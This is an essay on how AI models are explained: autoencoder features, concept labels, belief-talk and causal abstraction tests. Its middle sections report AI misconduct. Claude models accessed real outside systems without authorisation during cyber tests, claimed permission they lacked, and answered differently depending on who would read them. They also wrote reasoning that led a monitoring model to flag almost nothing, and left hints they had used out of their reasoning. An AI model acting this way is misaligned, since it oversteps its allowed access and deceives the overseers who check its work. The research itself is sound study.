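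To see whether features could be divided, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as "scientists", "famous people", "German", "space and astronomy" and "words starting with a capital E". These parts resembled the features of smaller dictionaries. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, so the list of the Einstein feature's parts probably isn't complete either.

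The penalty on active features helps explain why large dictionaries contain such combinations. Suppose a network distinguishes three colours and three shapes. Six features could describe every combination, but a blue square would need two active features, "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, it would need only one. Training favours the nine-feature solution whenever the dictionary is large enough, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

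Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Choosing a size is like choosing between "scarlet" and "red" for Yablo's pigeon. If a model mentions Germany whenever someone asks about Einstein, "German" may be the most useful feature. If the model confuses Einstein with another physicist, a feature for Einstein alone may be better.

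The list can also change when the size stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activity from GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the random starting values. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run, but about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

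Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same part of the space each time. Similarly, two people might use entirely different directions to describe positions on the same floor, one measuring distances north and east, the other north-east and north-west. Hu and colleagues cite the result as a case where the individual parts vary while something at a higher level stays the same.

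But this shared region would be hard to label. By one measure, the unstable features spread over about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the layer's activity, far too many for a single word to describe. Stability is more useful as a check on labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, while the labels could still score highly.

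### What people learn from concept explanations

The tests of labels above mostly check whether a model can predict when a feature is active. Other researchers have tested whether people can use concept explanations to predict what a whole network will do. *Overlooked Factors* showed 125 people the concepts that counted for or against each possible answer and asked them to predict the network's output. With eight concepts, they were right 65 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only example pictures, but individual results varied too widely for this difference to mean much.

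Adding more concepts made the explanations harder to use, even though it can make them more complete. People recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in a picture when the list had eight, but only 57 per cent when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, but some methods use hundreds.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested nearly 1,000 people on four kinds of explanation. Two were heatmaps and two used prototypes, which are small pieces of training pictures that a network compares with a new picture. A prototype explanation for a species of bird might match the wing in a new photograph to a wing from a training picture. On average, people found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When asked to pick the correct prediction from four, each shown with an explanation, they succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.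 People's judgements of which pieces looked alike also often differed from the networks' similarity scores, so a match that counted strongly towards a prediction could look wrong to a person.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and asked people for finer ratings than they can reliably give. The first objection is serious, because the networks add up these strengths to reach a prediction. But hiding them can't easily explain why people found so many explanations of wrong predictions convincing.

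Neither study used Rozenblit and Keil's procedure for measuring the illusion of explanatory depth, but one could adapt it to concept labels. People would read a feature's label, rate how well they understood what the feature does in the model, and then predict how the output would change if the feature were turned off. If they mistake knowing what activates a feature for knowing what it does, their ratings should fall after they see the results, even if the label is accurate.

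### Changing a feature to test its label

Some labels pass this kind of test. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model said it was the bridge. In an earlier example cited by Hu and colleagues, David Bau and others turned off units labelled "tree" in a network that generates pictures, and trees disappeared from its scenes. Someone who knows these labels can change what the model does, which on Ylikoski's account is one sign of understanding.

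Such results are good evidence that the model uses a feature, but they don't show what the feature does in the computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about a newer method, which replaces the list of features with a plain English description. Researchers at Anthropic used it to measure whether a model was aware of being tested. When they pushed the model's activity towards or away from that awareness, the measure changed as expected. The paper accepts that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but this doesn't settle whether "awareness" is the right word for that state.

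A successful intervention also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well autoencoders could be used to change one fact in a model without disturbing others. Their restricted autoencoders scored 0.73, and ordinary ones scored 0.72. A direction can be useful for changing behaviour even if many other directions would work just as well.

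This matters less to someone who wants to explain at a higher level what a model does. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm a language model used for a task stayed much the same during training and in larger models, while the parts that carried it out changed. A label for a step in such an algorithm could stay accurate after a list of the units involved had become outdated, just as "brake" still describes the same part of a car after a mechanic replaces the pads.

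Even a coarse label can help someone correct a model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues applied concept activation vectors to a network that graded photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and often graded mild cases as moderate. The label for a type of aneurysm that is more common in moderate cases also scored high for mild ones. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

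## Describing a model by its beliefs, goals and reasons

The third common way to describe a model is by its beliefs, goals and reasons, as people describe one another. They say that a model thought a file was missing, wanted to finish the job or ignored an instruction. Unlike feature attributions and concept labels, these descriptions don't require special software. They are often the easiest way to predict what a model will do next, but they can also make people think they know what happened inside it.

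### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three "stances" that someone playing chess against a computer might take to predict its moves.

From the physical stance, the player starts with the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature. In principle this gives the machine's next move, but nobody could do the calculation. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

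From the design stance, the player predicts the computer's move by following the instructions in the program and assuming that every part works as designed. The prediction is right unless something breaks. A part can be as large as a routine that proposes strategies or as small as a transistor, so the design stance covers several levels.

From the intentional stance, the player predicts that the computer will make the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has. The player doesn't need to know anything about the program, but has to assume that it is good and that it is working. The prediction will fail wherever the program has a weakness.

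Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent had to use the intentional stance. He didn't think any one stance was the correct one. An opponent, a programmer and a repairer can each take a different stance towards the same machine without contradicting one another.

The intentional stance takes little effort to use because it leaves out a system's parts. Dennett confidently predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say 35. The same prediction would hold for any Martians we could talk to, however their minds worked inside. Since the prediction doesn't rely on any account of how mathematicians work inside, its success can't support one account over another. Likewise, if someone expects a language model to add correctly and it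 does, that success doesn't support one account of the model's internal workings over another.

Dennett concluded that an explanation that stops at beliefs and desires leaves intelligence itself unexplained. He compared such an explanation to a loan. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed that something can understand the message, and must eventually repay the loan by finding a mechanism that does the recipient's job without understanding anything. Craver's warning about filler terms is similar, but Dennett thought the most promising way to study an unknown design was to describe its parts as if they sent messages, and then look for the mechanisms.

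### Patterns or parts

The intentional stance attributes beliefs to a system without describing its parts. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued for a middle position between treating beliefs as physical parts and treating them as only useful fictions. He compared them to centres of gravity, which are a good way of describing real forces even though nobody could cut one out of a chair.

His more precise argument uses a picture of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of 90. In each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, while "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If nine dots are the wrong colour, listing them adds about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots. The description is still much shorter than 900 bits. If half the dots, chosen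 at random, are wrong, the bars disappear and mentioning them saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

On this view, beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, and those patterns can have exceptions too. Dennett says that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90 per cent of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that would leave three, so the prediction would be far from certain but much better than a guess.

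Many philosophers think belief requires more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) says most contemporary philosophers of mind broadly accept a representational view, on which believing something involves having an inner representation with that content. The representation must also play the right role in reasoning and action. For example, someone who believes it is raining must be able to use that representation to draw conclusions and decide whether to take an umbrella. Jerry Fodor thought such representations were sentences in a language of thought.

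The entry also supports the other side with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is in his head.

The two views require different evidence for a sentence such as "The model believes that this is a test". On Dennett's view, it is enough that the sentence helps us predict the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations. On Fodor's view, the sentence could be false even if every prediction came true, because it is a claim about what is inside the model. Either view is reasonable, but someone who has only tested predictions can't draw conclusions about the model's inner parts.

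### What "it ignored the warning" leaves open

Suppose a model receives a warning and carries on regardless. "It ignored the warning" may be a good description, but at least three different things could have happened inside the model. The warning may have had almost no effect on the model's activity. It may have produced a clear pattern of activity that later steps didn't use. Or later steps may have used that pattern, but something else outweighed it.

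An engineer would need to know which case applies, because displaying the warning more prominently might help in the first and do nothing in the third. When we say a person ignored a warning, we usually mean they noticed it, so a listener may assume the model registered the warning too. Words such as "wanted" and "thought" have similar implications, and a listener who takes them as reports of inner causes has confused two levels of analysis.

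It is also hard to identify a single belief or goal from what someone does. In Dennett's example, a man is standing under a tree. If we assume he wants to stay dry, we can infer that he thinks it is raining, but a different belief and desire could have led him to stand there too.

### Why some Claude models carried on

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

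Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described three of the incidents in July. It explained that the models seemed to have believed that their targets were part of the simulation. In September the company said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

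The two faults are related in the same way as the belief and the desire of the man under the tree. A careful agent that sincerely believed everything around it was simulated would have carried on, and so would an agent that knew the systems were real and didn't care. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers went back to particular points in the records of three incidents, changed what the model had just read or written, and let it continue from there.

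| Model | What the researchers added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Carried on about as often as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Stopped what it had been about to do, though in 22 per cent of cases it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Backed off every time, compared with 5.5 per cent without the statement |
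| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Carried on about as often as before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the target 23 per cent of the time instead of 69 |

The three models acted in much the same way, but the experiments suggest that different beliefs mattered in each case. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real, but its actions depended on whether it had permission. The internal model's actions depended on whether the target was real. With Mythos 5, signs that the target was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. At one point, they raised the share of replies saying that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent but hardly affected the model's actions.

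These distinctions help someone choose what to change, and a list of the models' outputs would not have revealed them. For Opus 4.7, for example, a notice about permission would be a better safeguard than more proof that a company exists.

The explanation that Mythos 5's task biased how it read the evidence also predicts that the model would read the same evidence differently without the task. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only 1 per cent of its steps. Part of the gap is probably because the researchers asked the copies directly, and nobody had asked the model during the incident. But the model had described the evidence as part of a simulation 72 per cent of the time, so being asked can't explain the whole gap.

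#### Where the assumption of rationality fails

In another experiment, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it could deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came last in its context, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

An agent that had understood and accepted the rule should still follow it three turns later. We could say that the model forgot or got carried away, but we could have explained any other result equally well in this way. The effect of the distance between an instruction and an action depends on how the model works, and we learn about it from the design stance. Dennett expected intentional predictions to become more awkward as we allow more exceptions to rationality, until we do better by studying the design.

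Another problem with "reckless" is that it suggests a trait that a model carries from one situation to the next. In a simulated test that Anthropic based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 27 per cent. In another test, where a model could not finish its task without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 per cent. The tests counted different actions, but they ranked the two models in opposite orders, so a model's recklessness in one would have been a poor guide to its recklessness in the other.

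#### What the explanation leaves open

Saying that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way does not explain how it came to do so. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training but found no single one. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes for several models and did not become more common as training went on. The company suggests that, because so much of their training takes place in simulations, its models may be too ready to conclude that they are in one.

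It has better evidence about what reduces the behaviour. The researchers trained another version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in appropriate behaviour, such as accepting that a task is impossible. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This shows which training helps, but not which steps inside the model turned signs of a real system into a sentence about a simulation.

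### What readers add to an explanation

In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another, so that AI researchers could use it. People explain deliberate actions mainly by the reasons for them, such as what the person believed and wanted. They give only a few of the many causes, and which ones they choose depends on the alternative they are comparing with what happened.

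In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) used findings of this kind to work out what explanations of AI leave for readers to fill in. Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera had led the software to read a 20 km/h sign as 50, so the car was going too fast when it reached a hidden bump.

A reader who understands this fully knows that the software represented a limit of 50, and that the sign, the camera and the debris caused it to do so. The reader also knows the outside cause, the bump, which contributed to the crash without affecting the limit the software represented. Finally, the reader knows a contrast, such as what would have happened with a clean camera.

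Most explanation methods supply only some of these. A feature attribution might mark the word "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" This shows that the word affected the model's output, but not whether the model treated it as a country name or a kind of food. Readers who assume it was treated as a country name will expect "Indian" to affect the output too, while those who assume it was treated as food will expect that of "fish".

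A concept label doesn't identify which part of the input the model responded to. A model said to have recognised whiskers in a photograph of a cat may have responded to long blades of grass in the background, and would then find whiskers in other pictures of grass. Readers given only the label will naturally assume that the model responded to the cat's whiskers.

Jacovi and colleagues found at least one such gap in every method they examined. They worked with an imagined reader rather than real ones, so they identified where misunderstandings could arise but did not measure how often they occur.

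Their standard of success is also rather generous. They count an explanation as successful if the reader's idea of the model fits what the reader later observes, even if it doesn't match how the model works. By this standard, someone who believes the whiskers explanation and never sees a picture with long grass has received a successful explanation. They accept that the result depends on how hard people look for contradictions, and recommend letting readers question the model and test their ideas on new cases. That is good advice, but it relies heavily on readers who may already feel that they understand.

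### When a model explains itself

Many models can now explain their own answers in writing. Jacovi and colleagues group these explanations with concept labels, because both describe what the model supposedly represented but not what caused it. An explanation such as "because it has whiskers" is a reason a person might give, so it belongs to the intentional level, even though it comes from the model whose mechanism we want to understand.

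Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its procedure when it claimed to have carried the 1. A model can also give a sensible reason that isn't what produced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another study from Anthropic, measured how often written reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. The researchers asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for later ones, but the method is good because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

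Answers to direct questions can be unreliable in other ways. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access its target, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when promised that the reply would stay private, and in 13 per cent otherwise, so its answers depended partly on who it was told would read them.

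Other models can also accept such explanations as true. Anthropic tested a monitoring system, itself based on a language model, on the records of the incidents. When the monitor could see only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When it could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1 per cent, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

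A model's written reasoning can still be one of the causes of what it does next, because the text it has already written is part of its input. Adding one sentence to the internal model's reasoning made it back off every time. Someone who wants to know whether a particular sentence mattered can change it and see what the model does.

#### Explaining a picture without seeing its colours

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether such explanations help people notice what a system can't do. The systems answered questions about pictures and gave a reason for each answer. For half of the items, the researchers removed the colour from the pictures before the systems received them. Participants always saw the pictures in colour and didn't know about the change. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 saw the reasons as well.

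Some of the reasons mentioned colours that the systems could not see. One system was given a summer scene in greyscale and asked what season it showed. It answered autumn, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It presumably guessed the colour, since trees are usually green. A person who says that the trees are green has normally seen their colour, and readers may have assumed that the system had too.

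The researchers had chosen pictures for which the systems gave wrong answers without colour. Even so, people who read the reasons rated the systems more highly than people who saw only the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of this system's ability to recognise colours in photographs was 2.36, compared with 1.73 in the other group. They rated its overall competence at 1.96, compared with 1.64. They also gave higher ratings to all its other abilities, including recognising shapes and materials, and to the other systems.

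The ratings stayed low, so people could tell that something was wrong. Part of the rise in the colour ratings is understandable, because participants had to judge whether the system identified colours correctly, and "green" was correct for the picture in front of them. But the reasons didn't lead people to the actual fault. Participants who saw them rated colour recognition a little below the other abilities, and so did participants who saw none.

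#### Comparing beliefs with mechanisms

Sieker and colleagues compared explanations with no explanations, so their results don't show whether talk of reasons misleads people more than talk of mechanisms. Jacovi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues that came closer to testing this. Both computer science students and people without that training attributed human-like minds to AI systems after reading explanations, and did so more strongly when the explanations were in ordinary language. But a person can attribute a mind to a system and still predict its behavior correctly.

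A direct test would give two groups the same facts in different words. One group could read that the system can't see colours and assumes that leaves are green. The other could read that the system receives no information about colour and produces the colour word that most often goes with leaves. Both groups would rate their understanding, then predict what the system will say about a tree with red leaves and explain why. If talk of beliefs causes an illusion of understanding, the first group should rate their understanding higher but predict and explain no better.

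Both groups need to get the same facts, because explanations by belief and by mechanism usually contain different information, and an advantage for one group could otherwise come from the extra information rather than the wording. The first group could quite possibly do better on the red leaves, since "assumes that leaves are green" is easy to remember and leads directly to the right prediction. The second group might do better if the experimenter asked what would happen after a change to the training data.

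### Looking for beliefs and traits inside a model

On Fodor's view, researchers could settle whether a model has a certain belief by finding that belief inside the model. The philosopher David Chalmers set out this aim in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that researchers should look for attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be, as well as for single concepts. An active feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may show that a model is processing something to do with the bridge, but not whether the model believes the bridge is open, doubts that it is, or is only repeating a question about it. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system, and he found existing methods still well short of it.

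Anthropic tried something like this on a small scale in its 2026 assessment, to find out whether Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. One tool described the model's internal activity in plain English. At 234 steps, the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool described the surroundings as real. A second tool, which compares the model's activity with the activity that usually comes before a particular word, found slightly more signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" than it did in comparable passages.

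Anthropic calls this evidence weak, partly because the first tool can produce false descriptions. In some cases the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment, so the description may have come from the text rather than from a hidden motive. For the internal research model, the researchers checked answers in which it had decided to stop and found no reliable sign of rationalising. This comparison is useful, but those answers also contained no argument for continuing, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

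At present, descriptions of a model's beliefs, goals and reasons mostly attach intentional language to a pattern of activity. For example, "It was looking for an excuse" becomes "Its activity at this point meant that it was looking for an excuse". The second version sounds more like a mechanism but explains no more than the first.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits, including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Starting from a description of a trait, they instructed the model to show it in some answers and avoid it in others. They then subtracted the model's average activity in the second set from its average activity in the first to get a direction for the trait. When they pushed the model's activity in that direction, it showed more of the trait.

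They also found that the direction helped predict the effects of further training. For example, training on some collections of text moved a model's activity towards flattery, and the further it moved, the more the model flattered people. By measuring the texts against the direction before training, the researchers could estimate which ones would have this effect, which they could not have done if they had known only that a model flattered people.

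This partly connects the levels, because it links a trait word to something in the training data, a measurable change inside the model and a change in behaviour. How the internal change leads to the flattering sentence is still unknown. The trait names also need the same caution as other concept labels. The researchers found the direction for evil by telling a model to behave badly, so it could partly be a direction for playing a villain, and a model that plays villains well in a story may be harmless elsewhere.

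## Testing the link between levels and stating where an explanation stops

A model that answers 95 when asked for 36 plus 59 may have carried the 1 or followed some other procedure, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. We have to test whether a description of the procedure matches what happens inside the model. Causal abstraction is an exact standard for such tests. It holds between two descriptions of a system when changes made in the simpler one match corresponding changes in the detailed one.

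### The condition

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as one equation:

$$\tau\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{I}\leftarrow\mathbf{i}}(\mathbf{x})\bigr)=\mathcal{H}_{\tau(\mathbf{I}\leftarrow\mathbf{i})}\bigl(\tau(\mathbf{x})\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the detailed system, such as a neural network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple one, such as a short algorithm, and $\mathbf{x}$ is an input to the network. The intervention $\mathbf{I}\leftarrow\mathbf{i}$ sets the units $\mathbf{I}$ to the values $\mathbf{i}$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The map $\tau$ translates the network's states, inputs and interventions into those of the algorithm.

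On the left, we intervene in the network, then translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention, then run the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same state.

The map can leave out a lot. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that it always breaks down into three operations: ignoring some units, merging several units into one variable, and merging several values into one. Describing Yablo's scarlet card as "red" merges values.

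### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with an imagined network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. Suppose the network always gives the right total, and we suspect that one of its units carries the sum of the first two numbers.

We first run the network on a source input, (4,5,0), and record the unit's value. We then run it on a base input, (1,2,3), but replace the unit's value with the recorded one. If the unit carries the sum of the first two numbers, this replaces 3 with 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the unit carries the sum of the last two, this replaces 5 with 5, and the network should output 1 + 5 = 6.

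An answer of 12 would rule out the second hypothesis. An answer of 6 would be harder to interpret, because the network also gives 6 for (1,2,3) without any intervention, so the unit might have no effect. The choice of source therefore matters. With the paper's own source, (4,5,6), both hypotheses predict 12.

| What the unit carries | Answer with source (4,5,6) | Answer with source (4,5,0) | Answer with source (4,5,1) |
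|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| The total of all three | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With (4,5,1), all four possibilities lead to different answers. One swap is still not enough, because a unit could produce a 12 here for some other reason. The 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs of base and source, and a computer could easily try them all on a small network. For larger models, researchers have to test a sample of the pairs.

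### Scoring many swaps

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps in which they agree:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\,y^{\mathcal{L}}_k=y^{\mathcal{H}}_k\,\bigr]$$

$N$ is the number of swaps, $y^{\mathcal{L}}_k$ is the network's answer after swap number $k$, and $y^{\mathcal{H}}_k$ is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap. The symbol before the brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. This score is usually called interchange intervention accuracy.

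A network can do a task perfectly and still score below 100 per cent on how well it matches an algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that decides whether two statements are both true and is right on all four possible inputs. Testing each of two variables with all 16 pairs of base and source inputs gives 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so it scores 26 out of 32, or 81.25 per cent.

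A low score may also mean that we looked in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues describe a network for the same task whose two units each hold a mixture of both inputs. It answers "true" if the two units add up to more than 1.8. When the first statement is false and the second true, the units have the values −0.34 and 0.94. When both are true, the first unit has the value 0.60. If that unit carried the first statement, transplanting 0.60 into the first case should make the network answer "true", but 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the hypothesis fails for single units. But if we describe the same two values along axes tilted by 20 degrees, each axis carries exactly one statement and every swap produces the expected answer. The paper introduces a method that searches for such rotations automatically.

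An algorithm can match a model perfectly even when one of the algorithm's variables has a misleading name. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. An algorithm with a variable for "the first word implies the second" matched the model in every swap. Closer inspection showed that the part of the model that seemed to carry this relation held the two words side by side, without the relation between them.

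### A map that does the algorithm's work

Tilting the axes let a correct explanation pass the test, but a more flexible map can also let a false one pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any reversible map, however complicated, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. They assume that the possible inputs form a countable set, such as all finite strings of text, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They also assume that each layer's activity still identifies the input and that each layer can lead to every possible answer.

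The last two assumptions explain the result. Because the activity identifies the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, it can produce activity that leads to the answer the algorithm would give. The map is then carrying out the algorithm's computation itself, and the network may have reached its own answers in a completely different way.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task used sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm uses the order of the names to pick one. With flexible maps, it matched language models with random weights in 100 per cent of swaps, although these models can't do the task. When the researchers allowed only linear maps, which here meant little more than rotations, the score came close to 100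 per cent only in a model that had finished training.

One reply is therefore to allow only linear maps. This works if networks store information in a way that a linear map can pick out, and researchers disagree about how often they do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable in any other way, though small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence of more complicated storage in language models, and shows that some linear maps also find false pathways, which link unrelated features so that together they imitate the algorithm's variable. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, but rotations alone failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

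Another reply is to test the map on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible maps scored badly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the training sentences. This is good evidence that the maps had partly memorised the names. Testing on new cases doesn't remove the problem, though, because the maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, and a researcher who tested only those would have noticed nothing wrong. A score is much easier to judge if researchers also report the type of map, the result on inputs very different from the training sentences, and the result for an untrained network.

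### Several explanations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" is true.

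The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 consistent ways of assigning logical operations to its units, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. Both passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where each of an algorithm's variables is located in a network.

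When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This suggests the problem is partly that the task is so simple, because two true-or-false inputs give only four combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail.

Larger models have the problem too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well, because a large network has so many sets of connections that some inevitably add up to nearly the same result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons from pretrained language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common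 when it was high.

The method also affects which circuit a researcher finds. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), different wordings of the same task lead to systematically different circuits. The paper also compares damaging parts of a working network with restoring parts of a damaged one. If several parts are all necessary, damaging any of them spoils the answer, while restoring only one does nothing. If any one of them is enough, restoring one repairs the answer but damaging one has no effect, so a researcher who only damages parts will overlook those that have a backup. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices, all defensible, and found that the evidence about circuits changed with them. A company could therefore file quite different explanations of the same model with a regulator without making what an expert would call a mistake.

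Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. Several explanations of a network might likewise be equally acceptable if each helps people predict and control it. This is convincing as long as the explanations agree about the effects of everything a person plans to do. An engineer who wants to remove some units from a network can't ignore the difference between two circuits if only one contains those units.

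The number of circuits that pass a test also matters for the sense of understanding. Méloux and colleagues link people's expectation of a single explanation to their wish for a definite conclusion. A paper that presents one circuit satisfies this wish, and its readers cannot know that 84 others would have passed the same test.

### Comparing two networks without naming the procedure

Researchers can sometimes show that two networks follow the same procedure without saying what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of a network by changing only parts that have no influence on how it does the task. If a second network follows the same procedure, its activity should resemble that of the variants about as closely as the first network's does. A score near 1 means researchers can't use this resemblance to distinguish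 the two networks, and a score near 0 means they can.

They first tried this on networks they had built themselves, so they knew the procedure each one used. The task was to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four procedures sorted the numbers and two counted them. Networks that sorted scored 0.43 with one another on average, and 0.01 with networks that counted. On the task of naming who receives something, language models scored an average of 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

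Researchers can tell when they have answered the question of whether two networks work in the same way, and a positive answer could let them study a small model instead of a large one. But Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of the language models they could safely change, and they relied on circuits that others had found for this. If those circuits aren't unique, the comparison partly depends on which ones researchers happened to find first.

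### From a finding to a mechanism

Passing a swap test answers only some questions about a mechanism. Hu and colleagues use the history of neuroscience to separate these questions, and their principles fit the adding network well.

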